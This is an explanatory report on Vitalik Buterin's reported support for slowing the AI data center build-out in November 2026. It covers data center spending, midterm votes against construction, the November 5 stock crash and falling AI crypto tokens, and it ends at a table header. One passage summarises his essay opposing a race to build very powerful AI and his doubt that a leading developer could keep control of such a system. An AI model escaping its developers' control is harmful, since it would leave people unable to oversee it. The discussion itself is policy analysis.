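# Vitalik Buterin's support for slowing the AI data center race, November 2026

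## What did Vitalik Buterin say about AI data centers in November 2026?

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether. On November 9, 2026, the crypto news site Coinspeaker reported that he supports slowing the race to build AI data centers. Days earlier, US voters had elected candidates who promised to restrict them, and AI shares had crashed. The Coinspeaker article appears to be the only public record of Buterin's remark, so it takes care to work out what he endorsed and how firmly.

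### Ethereum, data centers and AI tokens

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so that no single company can alter it. Ethereum's ledger can also run small programs called smart contracts, which hold and move money according to fixed rules. Developers use them to build lending services and exchanges that work without a bank, known as decentralized finance, or DeFi. Buterin still proposes changes to Ethereum's design and writes long essays about technology in general.

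One of those essays, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), explains his outlook well. It is a warm but qualified reply to a manifesto for faster technological progress that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the same year. Fortune (2023) also contrasted the two men's manner and found that Buterin showed no contempt for people who disagree. Buterin expects technology to make the future far better than the present, and he rejects the idea that society should aim to keep things roughly as they are. But he thinks that "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He thinks the profit motive will not pick out the most beneficial technologies by itself, so people have to choose them deliberately. He calls this approach d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of the others. Someone with these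 views can support most inventions and still want a particular one to arrive later.

An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use these chips to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users. Compute is the amount of calculation available for this work. It depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they run, so 10,000 chips running for 30 days supply as much compute as 30,000 identical chips running for 10 days. The build-out is the construction of new AI data centers, along with the chips, electricity and borrowing it requires.

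Two kinds of slowdown are easy to confuse here. A build-out slowdown means that companies build data centers more slowly, for any reason. A capability slowdown means deliberately slowing the improvement of the strongest AI models. A build-out slowdown might lead to a capability slowdown, but it might not, since developers can also improve their models by finding better methods.

AI tokens are tradable crypto coins whose issuers say their projects serve AI in some way. A prominent example is TAO, the coin of the Bittensor network. Buying a token does not normally give the buyer a share in a data center or in a company such as OpenAI, so token prices can collapse while data center construction continues as planned.

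### What Coinspeaker reported

Francis (2026) wrote in *Crypto Bubble Check* that "Vitalik Buterin backs slowing the AI data center race," then cited a 29.7% fall in AI tokens over 30 days and asked whether the AI crypto bubble was popping. Democrats had just won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to pause or slow data center construction, as Parekh (2026) recounted in *AI*. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, put the losses in November's market crash at some $3 trillion.

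That line is a reporter's paraphrase. No post, recording or transcript of Buterin making the remark appears to have surfaced, and no second outlet seems to have reported it independently. It is unclear where he made it, whom he was answering, whether he attached conditions, or exactly when he said it. He must have made the remark before Francis published on November 9, but it could be days or conceivably months older, because he had expressed a similar view on the social network X by February 2026.

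Francis also described the remark in two ways that are not equivalent. In the line above, Buterin supports slowing a race to build data centers. In the headline, he "Backs an AI Slowdown", which most readers would take to mean slower progress in AI itself. Buterin may well want both, but the headline relies on the assumption that fewer data centers mean slower AI progress, which people who study AI disagree about. It is therefore safer to attribute the narrower wording to him.

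The link to token prices appears to be Francis's own. It is a natural link for a crypto news site to make, since many of its readers hold these coins. An investor could reason that fewer data centers would weaken the AI boom and reduce demand for AI-branded tokens, but there is no sign that Buterin made this argument. The timing also makes it less likely that prices fell in response to him, because the 30-day period ending November 9 began on October 10, about three weeks before November.

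### His other appearances that month

Buterin answered questions in public at least twice in the week before the article, and either occasion could have been the source.

The first was on November 3, at a Hong Kong satellite session of Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, which he joined by video link. ETHTAO (2026) published a Chinese transcript, *以太坊的未来、安全与 AI* ("Ethereum's future, security and AI"). Asked about risk in DeFi, Buterin said that attackers increasingly use AI to find weaknesses in software, and that nervous users might withdraw their money and look for simpler, safer options. Asked about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, he predicted that AI would become a new kind of user interface and agents would routinely pay for services by themselves. He said the payments company Stripe is already exploring this, so Ethereum has to offer something that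 ordinary finance can't, and he suggested privacy and smart contracts. He imagined a public order book on the blockchain, where anyone can post an offer as a smart contract and other people's agents scan the offers for ones worth accepting.

He did not mention data centers or how fast AI should develop in his first five answers. The session also took place on US election day, before the votes were counted, so a remark responding to the result could not have come from it.

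A day later he spoke to Moneycontrol, an Indian business news site. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work*, they discussed what AI can do for Ethereum. Buterin said AI could shorten the work on Lean Ethereum, a multiyear upgrade meant to improve the network's performance without weakening its security. He said the work might have taken 20 years without AI, by the standards of five years earlier. He also said that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code behaves as intended, could help developers judge whether their code and algorithms are safe. EconoTimes reported no comments about data centers from the interview.

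In both appearances, Buterin sounds like a satisfied user of AI. He could still want the data center build-out to slow, because the tools he praised already exist and new data centers mostly affect future AI. But neither appearance confirms Francis's report.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on November 28, almost three weeks after the Coinspeaker article, is the best first-hand evidence of his thinking that month. In it, Buterin disagrees with the blogger Scott Alexander, whom he counts among his heroes, about "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). SURA is the idea that people who work at a leading AI company and think it is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and explain their worries to the media and to governments. Alexander opposes this and wants to keep open an alternative, "plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies race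 to build very powerful AI before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe before they release it.

Buterin objected that plan C amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist case for racing. In both, people conclude that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it first. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* summarised his argument that if several companies adopted plan C at once, each would start to see the others' speed as a threat, and the plan would turn into the race it was supposed to manage. He also doubted some of the premises, including that a front-runner under such pressure could keep control of what it had built.

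By the end of November, Buterin had publicly opposed, in his own words, racing to build the most powerful AI. This makes Francis's report more plausible but does not confirm it. The essay is about AI companies racing to build the strongest model, while the remark is about a race to build data centers, and Buterin's remedies for the first need not involve slowing the second. The remedies EconoTimes listed, there and in *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, include defensive AI tools in many hands, oversight across borders, and wider access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He also suggested physically splitting a model's parameters between jurisdictions so that no single organization holds them all. Neither EconoTimes account mentions data centers.

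### The word "probably"

In a softer version of the remark, slowing the race is "probably" good. Neither Francis's headline nor his one-line summary includes that word, and no text of Buterin's own confirms it. The hedge would fit his November 28 essay, though. He began it by putting his confidence in all of it at "medium", and he called anyone with more than medium confidence about where things are going "totally crazy".

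The word "probably" matters because the argument for the remark depends on two claims, that fewer data centers would slow AI and that slower AI would be better. Suppose someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, and their estimate for the second doesn't depend on whether the first is true. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so "probably" still fits. At 70% each, the chance is 0.49, slightly worse than a coin toss. Thinking that each claim is probably true is therefore not enough to justify calling the conclusion probable, at least by this argument.

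Someone might also welcome fewer data centers because of electricity bills, or because they think investors are about to lose a great deal of money, and neither reason depends on AI slowing down. If fast AI carries even a modest risk of catastrophe, a slowdown could be worthwhile with well under a 50% chance of helping, just as people insure houses that will almost certainly not burn down. "Probably good" expresses the likelihood of a benefit but not its size. Francis's verb, "backs", omits the likelihood and makes a tentative judgment sound like a campaign position.

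### Approving of a slowdown and asking for a law

"Backs" could also mean either that Buterin was pleased to see construction slow down or that he wanted governments to slow it down.

Someone can consistently welcome slower data center construction and still distrust a moratorium, which is a legal halt to new construction for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Construction can slow because lenders get nervous or the local grid has no power to spare, and a bystander can approve of that without proposing anything. For a moratorium, legislators have to decide which buildings count, when the halt ends and who can lift it. They also have to consider whether developers will build in the next state or abroad instead.

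Buterin's record suggests that he distinguishes between welcoming a slowdown and wanting a law to impose one. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a data center moratorium in December 2025, Buterin argued for preparing an emergency "pause button" on computing power instead of slowing AI at that point, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. In the later comments on X, which Coinlive relayed, he was open to restricting the supply of industrial-grade hardware but doubted that blocking data centers in densely populated areas would change much by itself. Someone with those views could welcome the slowdown that voters and markets seemed to be producing in November 2026 and still vote against a local ban. Without Buterin's original words, the better reading is the more modest one, that he approved of a slowdown, since nobody has shown that he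 asked for a law.

### His interests in the matter

As Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin has a stake in its success. In an earlier post, which Unchained summarised, he criticised treating AI as a sprint toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He wanted Ethereum to help supply the "rails" for something safer, including tools that let people run AI on their own devices and ways to pay for AI services without handing over personal data. Fewer giant data centers and more AI on personal devices would suit that plan and his own interests, so a reader may want to discount his remark a little.

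The discount should be small, because some of his interests favor faster AI progress. He told Moneycontrol that AI could save Ethereum's developers years of work, and he told the Hong Kong audience that AI agents could become an important source of business on the network. Slower progress could delay both. But the AI-assisted attacks he described in Hong Kong threaten the DeFi services that run on Ethereum, and slower progress would give their developers more time to prepare.

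## Was the data center build-out slowing, and why?

Companies were spending more on data centers in late 2026 than ever before, so the slowdown that Buterin reportedly welcomed was still mostly a forecast. Some evidence supported the forecast. Local governments were stopping more projects than a year earlier, lenders had grown wary of the weaker builders, and electricity, memory chips and power equipment were in short supply. A single project can face all these problems at once, so it is hard to say how much each one slows construction.

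### What companies were spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of the build-out. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined capital spending (money for long-lasting things such as buildings and chips) from July to September at over $210 billion. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of it went to data centers. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion.

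The four companies also tell investors what they expect to spend over the whole year. They raised those figures sharply between January and July, then barely changed them in October. Fitzgerald's tally, in billions of dollars, runs as follows:

| Company | Expected 2026 spending, January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
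| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft made the only cut in October, which it attributed to outside firms delivering capacity late. The company had the money and apparently still wanted the data centers.

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Their October plans called for roughly $205–225 billion more in the last three months of the year, about as much as in the previous quarter, which was a record. Google expected its spending to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely that year.

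Other totals for 2026 are higher because they count more companies or more kinds of payment. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cited a July estimate of nearly $800 billion, including certain leases and customers' prepayments, for the largest cloud companies.

Engineers usually measure a data center by the electricity it can draw, and gigawatts (billions of watts) are now a common unit for the biggest sites. Ethan Xu, who works in the industry, told the Chinese-language programme Silicon Valley 101 (2026), in *AI撞上美国“新世界”* ("AI runs into America's 'new world'"), that a one-gigawatt data center might cost $50 billion. At that price, the four companies' spending for 2026 would pay for at most 15 gigawatts.

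The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in its November 2026 outlook that data centers worldwide would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World. The extra 515 terawatt-hours a year equal an average draw of about 59 gigawatts. The agency attributes about three quarters of the growth to AI facilities.

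### How much depends on borrowing

Until recently the largest companies could pay for new data centers with earnings from their other businesses, but they now have much less room to do so. Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running their businesses and paying for investments, had fallen to $62.4 billion over the previous twelve months, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. To spend more in 2027, the companies will have to earn more, use up savings, borrow, or get somebody else to pay for the buildings.

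Meta already does the last of these. It owns 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will pay rent once they open in 2028 and 2029. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Google would find it hard to back out of these commitments quickly if it changed its mind about AI, even though they aren't loans.

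Debt matters most for the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that fill data centers with AI chips and rent them out. They have no other large business, such as a search engine or online shop, to support them while they wait for customers to pay. Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, whose price reflects how likely they think the company is to default. On November 5 the price for CoreWeave reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about 12.7% of the insured debt per year, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year (12.7% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 21%). The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge extra for taking the risk.

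### Governors, towns and permits

On November 3, Texas, Ohio and Georgia elected governors who had promised to pause or slow data center construction. The investment bank Evercore estimated that the three states have more than 40% of planned US capacity, while the news site Axios put their share at over half, as Parekh noted. Texas alone has more than 25% of the capacity planned by 2030, according to a report quoted in *AI on the Ballot* (Thompson, 2026).

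These shares need careful reading because "planned" covers everything from a half-finished building to a speculative application. The International Energy Agency says that planned projects in Texas far exceed what the grid can now support and that not all of them will be built. A governor who blocks a project doesn't slow the build-out if that project would never have got electricity.

Data centers also lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of these votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts; a one-gigawatt site would use 40 times that much. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban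 on new construction.

A ban in a small town affects the build-out only if someone wanted to build there. State governments have more power, but they divide it among several bodies. Christina Xu, whose firm invests in data centers, told Silicon Valley 101 that a governor can act fastest on permits the state has not yet issued. The legislature controls tax breaks, and a utility commission sets electricity rates and the terms for connecting to the grid.

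The pause in Texas began before the election. Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor, stopped new grid connections for data centers on August 3 and environmental permits on September 21, with audits due to run through December. Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that investors thought the pause was largely for show and expected Abbott to reverse it after the vote. Ruddock (2026) recounted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Abbott then lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Her win made a longer pause much more likely.

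It is uncertain how much longer the slowdown will last. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. The legislature will debate data center bills from January to May, and new laws would take effect in September. Ethan Xu thinks temporary halts could last until September. He calls considerable delays over the next one to two years almost certain, and he expects some projects to disappear because Hinojosa wants local residents to have a veto. Christina Xu thinks much of the opposition was election-season emotion. She pointed out that AI investment supplied about one percentage point of the US economy's 2.2% growth in the second quarter, which gives politicians little reason to shut it down for long. Hinojosa seemed open to compromise after the election, telling CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they have taken advantage of Texas.

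A compromise could still be expensive for developers. Ethan Xu estimates that paying for residents' extra electricity and water costs might add 5–10% to the price of a data center, which he considers bearable. With heavier taxes the increase might be 10–20%, or $5–10 billion on a $50 billion site. In Texas, the newly elected senator James Talarico has called for ending the sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock cites research putting the exemption's projected cost at close to $3.3 billion.

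### Gartner's estimate

Investors worried instead about whether AI would bring in enough money to justify this construction. On October 14 the research firm Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030. A company writes down an asset when it admits the asset is worth less than its accounts show.

Gartner expected AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). It forecast at most $3.6 trillion of revenue that could be credited to the data centers. It estimated that owners would need $8.5 trillion to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, which leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short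 of paying for itself*).

That gap is less serious than it sounds because it includes the full price of the equipment but only part of the revenue the equipment should earn. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years and its data centers between seven and 40. A server bought in 2029 should still earn money in 2033, but a comparison that stops in 2030 leaves that income out. Gartner allows for a later payoff, though it doesn't expect the 12% return before the end of 2032.

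Google or Amazon could probably wait that long, but a neocloud with loans to repay might not. Gartner expects spending on the rented AI computing that neoclouds sell to rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most of them to recover their investment before today's chips need replacing. It predicts that over 80% of them will no longer operate independently by 2030. Forecasts of AI revenue have been wrong before, but lenders have to decide now whether to finance neoclouds.

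### What caused the crash of November 5?

On Thursday, November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. An index of chip companies fell 12%, Nvidia lost 9% and its rival AMD lost 17%. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory two days earlier. MacCarthy and Klaus called that kind of explanation a rewriting of history. They argued that AI stocks had already fallen sharply because investors had realised that revenue would not match the investment, and that this contributed more to the crash than fear of regulation did.

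Share prices began falling before the vote. The Nasdaq Composite set its record on October 6. CoreWeave's shares dropped 17% in the week after Gartner's estimate, and on October 22 the Nasdaq had its steepest one-day fall since June. It fell 5.5% on November 5 and closed nearly 12% below its record, so it must have been about 7% below the record before that day's trading.

The neoclouds are stronger evidence of this. The Straits Times reported that CoreWeave had lost at least half its value since October 6, including 10% on the day of the crash, so it was already down at least 44% the evening before. Some of that loss came on November 4, after the result was known, but even if the stock fell 15% that day, it would have been down about 35% before the votes were counted.

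But those dates don't establish that weak revenue caused the October fall. Interest rates had risen late in the summer, which hurts companies that rely on borrowing, regardless of customer demand. Some investors may also have sold in October because polls led them to expect a Democratic win. MacCarthy and Klaus deny that the prospect of regulation caused the earlier losses, but the sequence they cite, in which CoreWeave fell after Gartner's estimate, doesn't rule that out.

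A fall in October also doesn't explain why the worst day came in the week of the election. The trading on November 4 is the best evidence that the vote mattered. The Dow Jones rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Microsoft and Amazon also rose, but the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, fell 13%. If investors had suddenly lost faith in demand for AI, they would have had reason to sell Microsoft and Amazon too. Selling the suppliers while buying their biggest customers makes more sense if investors expected companies to build fewer data centers and spend less on them.

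The main crash came a day later, which is odd because investors already knew the result on Wednesday. Gioino described heavy selling in Asia overnight, including a 5.28% fall in South Korea's main index, and disappointing results from the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm. This selling then led to more selling. Parekh noted that one fund which triples the daily movement of chip stocks lost 39% in a day, and funds of this kind have to sell after a fall. If such a fund has $100 of investors' money and $300 of exposure to chip stocks, it loses $36 when the stocks drop 12%. With $64 of investors' money left, its exposure should be $192, but it still has $264. It has to sell the extra $72, which pushes prices down further.

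The election most plausibly explains the timing and which companies suffered first. Worries about revenue and debt, which had been building for a month, explain why a vote that was partly about zoning and permits could do so much damage. MacCarthy and Klaus are persuasive about October but less so about November 5. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) noted that market coverage had not established the election as the sole cause.

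US technology stocks recovered slightly on November 6, and CoreWeave's shares rebounded the following week. Even after the crash, the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, was only 6% below its peak and up more than 7% for the year. Jones (2026) reported in *AI Sell-Off Overdone?* that the banks Morgan Stanley and UBS called the sell-off overdone on November 9.

### From share prices to building sites

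Amazon can keep building data centers when its share price falls, because it mostly pays its contractors from its own income. A neocloud relies more on loans. If lenders demand much higher interest, a project that would have been profitable may no longer be, and the company has to postpone or sell it.

Delay also costs money. Morgan Stanley argued that some projects could move from 2028 to 2029 rather than disappear, and that a longer investment cycle might leave the industry's finances healthier. But Jones pointed out that an individual company's revenue arrives later while interest keeps accumulating. A developer that had already borrowed half the cost of a $50 billion data center at 8% would owe an extra $2 billion in interest after a year's delay.

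There were early signs of this kind of caution. The Straits Times cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects that Nebius and two other firms were building for it. According to Parekh, by the morning after the election OpenAI's senior leaders were discussing whether to reset their data center capacity for 2027. Neither report shows that a building was cancelled.

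MacCarthy and Klaus cited the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who argued that the backlash might help AI companies by keeping them from overbuilding. If customers can support only 100 new data centers and companies plan 1,000, opponents who block some of the other 900 are preventing waste. On that view, a slowdown would do AI users very little harm, at least at first.

### Power, memory and chip packaging

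Even with supportive voters and patient lenders, companies could not have built everything they had planned. The International Energy Agency listed delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a single component) as the limits on growth. Any of these problems can leave a company with an empty data center or with chips it can't power.

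These problems were well known before the autumn. In September, while AI companies' chief executives were debating in San Francisco whether to slow down, engineers at a nearby conference described building as fast as possible. In *Full speed ahead*, Albertson (2026) reported the engineers' concern about how much power and memory AI needs. Ethan Xu said that he and his colleagues had expected electricity and electrical equipment to be the main causes of delay, with public opposition a secondary risk. After the election, he thought opposition might have become the larger risk.

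Thompson described the change as a moving bottleneck. The industry first ran short of computing hardware, then of memory, and was getting close to running short of power. Manufacturers can fix such shortages by making more, but to get permission, a company has to persuade people, who can keep refusing.

The shortages also make the effect of politics harder to measure. An eight-month moratorium may not delay a Texas project that already faced a two-year wait for a grid connection, provided the company can stay in the queue. But if the moratorium also stops work on the connection, as Abbott's pause did, it could lengthen the wait. Analysts who total the capacity "at risk" from politics don't necessarily separate these cases.

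### What had changed by early December

The clearest evidence of a slowdown comes from projects that never started. Community opposition stopped 16 US data centers between July and September 2026, before the election, up from seven in the same months of 2025, according to Relae figures cited in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae put the lost investment at $64 billion, an average of $4 billion per project.

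Projects were already being cancelled or delayed early in the year. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* put the value of those affected in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) counted at least $260 billion of cancelled investment in cases with local opposition from the start of 2026 to early November. Opposition wasn't necessarily the deciding reason in each case, and a developer who loses one site may find another.

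The $64 billion is not directly comparable to the $210 billion that the four largest companies spent in the same quarter, because developers would have spent the $64 billion over several years, and the $210 billion includes chips for buildings that already exist. The cancellations show that it had become harder to get approval for a new site, but they are little evidence of how fast work was going on sites that already had approval.

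That difference explains why spending and cancellations could rise together. A data center that opens in 2027 generally got its permits and financing some time ago, and EconoTimes reported that most projects due that year were already progressing. Projects due in 2028 or later face more risk. UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US capacity due to be added in 2028. One AI investor whom Parekh mentioned thought 25–35% of the 2027 build could also be at risk. That estimate is hard to reconcile with most 2027 projects already being under way, unless late equipment and nervous lenders hold up sites that already have permits.

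Spending is also an imperfect measure of the build-out. In the third quarter, Google put about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, and only 35% into data centers. If memory becomes more expensive, a company can spend more and get less equipment. The four companies also published their latest plans in late October, days before the vote, so the plans do not account for what the new governors might do.

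A month after the election, its effect on construction was not yet clear. Owens (2026), in *Data center development in flux after midterm election results*, described an industry watching for what the results would mean for the boom. By December 1, 55 local data center measures had passed across 13 states, and 52 of them favored limits on development. An expert at an industry conference in Boston suggested that some limits could help builders. If data center owners have to pay their own utility costs and use less clean water, neighbors may have fewer reasons to object to the next project.

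## Why did AI crypto tokens fall, and was it a bubble deflating?

AI tokens fell in October and November 2026 mainly because most of the crypto market did. They lost 29.7% in 30 days, about three times as much as Bitcoin, but several other altcoins (crypto coins other than Bitcoin) lost nearly as much as the AI tokens. Perhaps two to seven percentage points of the fall were specific to AI tokens. The fall is poor evidence of a bubble, but it is still reasonable to suspect one because the tokens' prices were hard to justify by the projects' likely earnings.

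### What an AI token buys

Three of the best-known AI tokens are Bittensor's TAO, FET and Render's RENDER, and they work quite differently.

Bittensor runs many competitions, called subnets, in which people do AI-related work such as running models, supplying computing power or making forecasts. Validators score the work, and the network pays both groups in newly created TAO. Customers may also pay for the results, but the network creates the new coins whether or not they do. Bittensor's rules cap the supply at 21 million TAO, the same limit as Bitcoin's. Since late 2025 the network has created about 3,600 TAO a day.

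FET began as the coin of Fetch.ai, which builds software agents that find services and pay one another. In 2024 it became the shared coin of several projects that formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Holders can spend FET on the network's services or stake it, which means locking it up to help run the network in return for rewards.

Render connects people who need graphics chips with people who have idle ones. Its first customers were mostly artists producing 3D images, and it later took on AI work, which uses the same kind of chip. When a customer pays for a job, the network destroys that amount's worth of its coin, RENDER. It pays chip owners with new coins, which it creates on a fixed schedule. If it destroys more coins than it creates, the supply shrinks and each remaining coin should become more valuable.

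A holder can spend the coin, stake it, sometimes vote on changes to the network, or sell it, but has no claim on anyone's profits.

The price of such a coin can therefore stay low even if the network finds many customers. Suppose customers buy $100 million of computing a year and must pay in a particular coin. A customer buys the coin and spends it, and the chip owner sells it again, all within two weeks. Each coin can then be used about 26 times a year, so these payments require only about $3.8 million worth of coins at any one time ($100 million ÷ 26). If sales double, customers need another $3.8 million worth. Buterin described this problem in a 2017 essay on valuing coines that people use only for payment. For the coin to be worth much more, people must have a reason to keep it. Staking rewards can provide one, and so can a rule like Render's that destroys coins. Many people keep coins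 simply because they hope the price will rise.

AI tokens are a very small part of the AI economy. They were worth $25 billion on September 22, according to CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together were spending that much on capital investment about every 11 days.

### Three times Bitcoin's fall

The 29.7% figure covers roughly the 30 days to November 9. Francis wrote that AI tokens had fallen three times as much as Bitcoin, which implies that Bitcoin fell about 10%.

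The 29.7% figure is less precise than its decimal point suggests, because he did not name an index in his summary and data sites disagree about which coins count as AI tokens. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Ether Decline as AI Sector Gains 0.83% in 24-Hour Snapshot* includes Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to verify that they are human, in its AI group. Indexes also weight their coins differently. If an index has two coins, and the larger makes up 80% of the total value and falls 20% while the smaller falls 50%, the index falls 26% when weighted by value and 35% when weighted equally.

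Bitcoin is also a misleading comparison. It is by far the largest crypto coin, and large funds hold it, so a seller can usually find a buyer without cutting the price much. Smaller coins have fewer regular buyers and tend to fall further when the whole market falls. Traders measure this tendency with beta. A coin with a beta of 2 typically falls 2% when Bitcoin falls 1%. If the AI tokens had a beta of 2, a 10% fall in Bitcoin would explain 20 percentage points of their 29.7% loss. A beta of 2.5 would explain 25 points, and a beta of 3 would explain all of it.

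Other altcoins provide a more direct test. Based on prices shown on crypto news pages in early October and early November, Bitcoin fell about 12%, while Solana, Chainlink, Dogecoin and Cardano, none of which is primarily an AI project, fell about 22–33%. The midpoint of their range is 27.5%, only about two points less than the AI tokens' loss.

This comparison probably makes the AI tokens look slightly too good, because the two periods don't quite match. Bitcoin fell about 12% in the altcoin comparison but about 10% in Francis's 30 days. If the altcoins' losses shrank in the same proportion, they would have been about 18–27% over his period, with a middle value near 23%. AI tokens would then have fallen about seven percentage points more than that middle value.

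So about two to seven points of the fall, less than a quarter of the total, were particular to AI tokens. This estimate is rough because four coins are a small sample and prices shown on news pages can update after an article appears, which makes their dates uncertain. Using the extremes of the two ranges, AI tokens could have done about three points better than the other altcoins or nearly 12 points worse. Even a 12-point difference is well below the 20-point gap between AI tokens and Bitcoin.

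Later losses also had little to do with AI branding. *Which Crypto Has Fallen the Most in November* (Daodu, 2026) reported on November 24 that Zcash, NEAR and Hedera had each lost over a third of their value in 30 days. Some lists count NEAR as an AI token, but Zcash is known for private payments and Hedera for business record-keeping. Those two coins show that a coin could lose a third of its value that autumn without being sold as an AI investment. Daodu was looking for the worst performers, so these losses don't represent the average altcoin.

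### Shares, a theft and forced selling

Other altcoins fell almost as far, but AI may still have been the cause, because fear about AI shares could have pulled down the whole crypto market. The order of events helps to distinguish this explanation from the others.

AI shares were already falling in October. On October 20, dpa-AFX's *Global AI Selloff Hurts Crypto Market Sentiment* (2026) linked weakness in crypto to a worldwide fall in AI shares, including a 3.7% drop in South Korea's main index. A week later, Francis's *China AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) put the losses in Chinese AI shares at $480 billion and US chip stocks at 24% below their high.

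AI tokens rose on October 20, when they should have fallen especially hard if investors had treated them as a substitute for AI shares. EconoTimes reported that afternoon that the AI group had gained 0.83% in 24 hours, a period that included the day's trading in Seoul, while Bitcoin lost 0.97% and Ether 1.08%. Part of the gain came from a few coins, including Quack AI, which rose 15.51%, and Worldcoin, which rose 9.27%. A single day can easily be an exception, but the rise counts against the idea that AI tokens simply copied AI shares.

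The fall in Chinese shares also seems unlikely to have directly lowered token prices much. Mainland China has banned crypto trading since 2021, so comparatively few investors there would have been selling both shares and tokens. The fall could still have lowered token prices indirectly by making investors elsewhere more nervous about AI.

The next shock came from within crypto on October 30, when Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, confirmed that hackers had broken in. It estimated that the attack affected $6.3 billion of assets, and The National's *Bitcoin slides below $77,000 after Binance hit by biggest crypto theft* (2026) linked it to North Korean hackers. Analysts believed it was the largest theft in crypto's history, according to The Irish Times' *Cryptocurrency exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion heist* (2026). Euronews' *Binance confirms major hack with more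 than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reported that more than $2.5 billion was already frozen, which would make it harder for the thieves to sell.

A theft like this can also lower the price of coins that weren't stolen. Binance halted withdrawals, so customers could not move their money elsewhere, and some probably worried they would never get it back. Professional traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell on several exchanges may also have traded less to protect themselves. Smaller coins suffer most when that happens because they depend on fewer such traders.

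*AI Selloff Triggers Broad Crypto Liquidation Wave* (Jones, 2026) described how the AI stock crash of November 5 then ended a post-election rally and set off forced selling across crypto. Forced selling happens because many traders borrow. A trader with $20 can borrow $80 and hold $100 of a coin. A 20% fall in the coin would wipe out the trader's $20, so the exchange usually sells the position somewhat before that point to protect the lender. That sale lowers the price and can trigger another trader's forced sale. Bitcoin fell, and so did the coins of Ethena, which issues a digital dollar, and Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, although neither of those two projects depends on demand for AI.

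Bitcoin's price on four dates gives a rough idea of how much each shock mattered:

| Date | Event | Bitcoin price |
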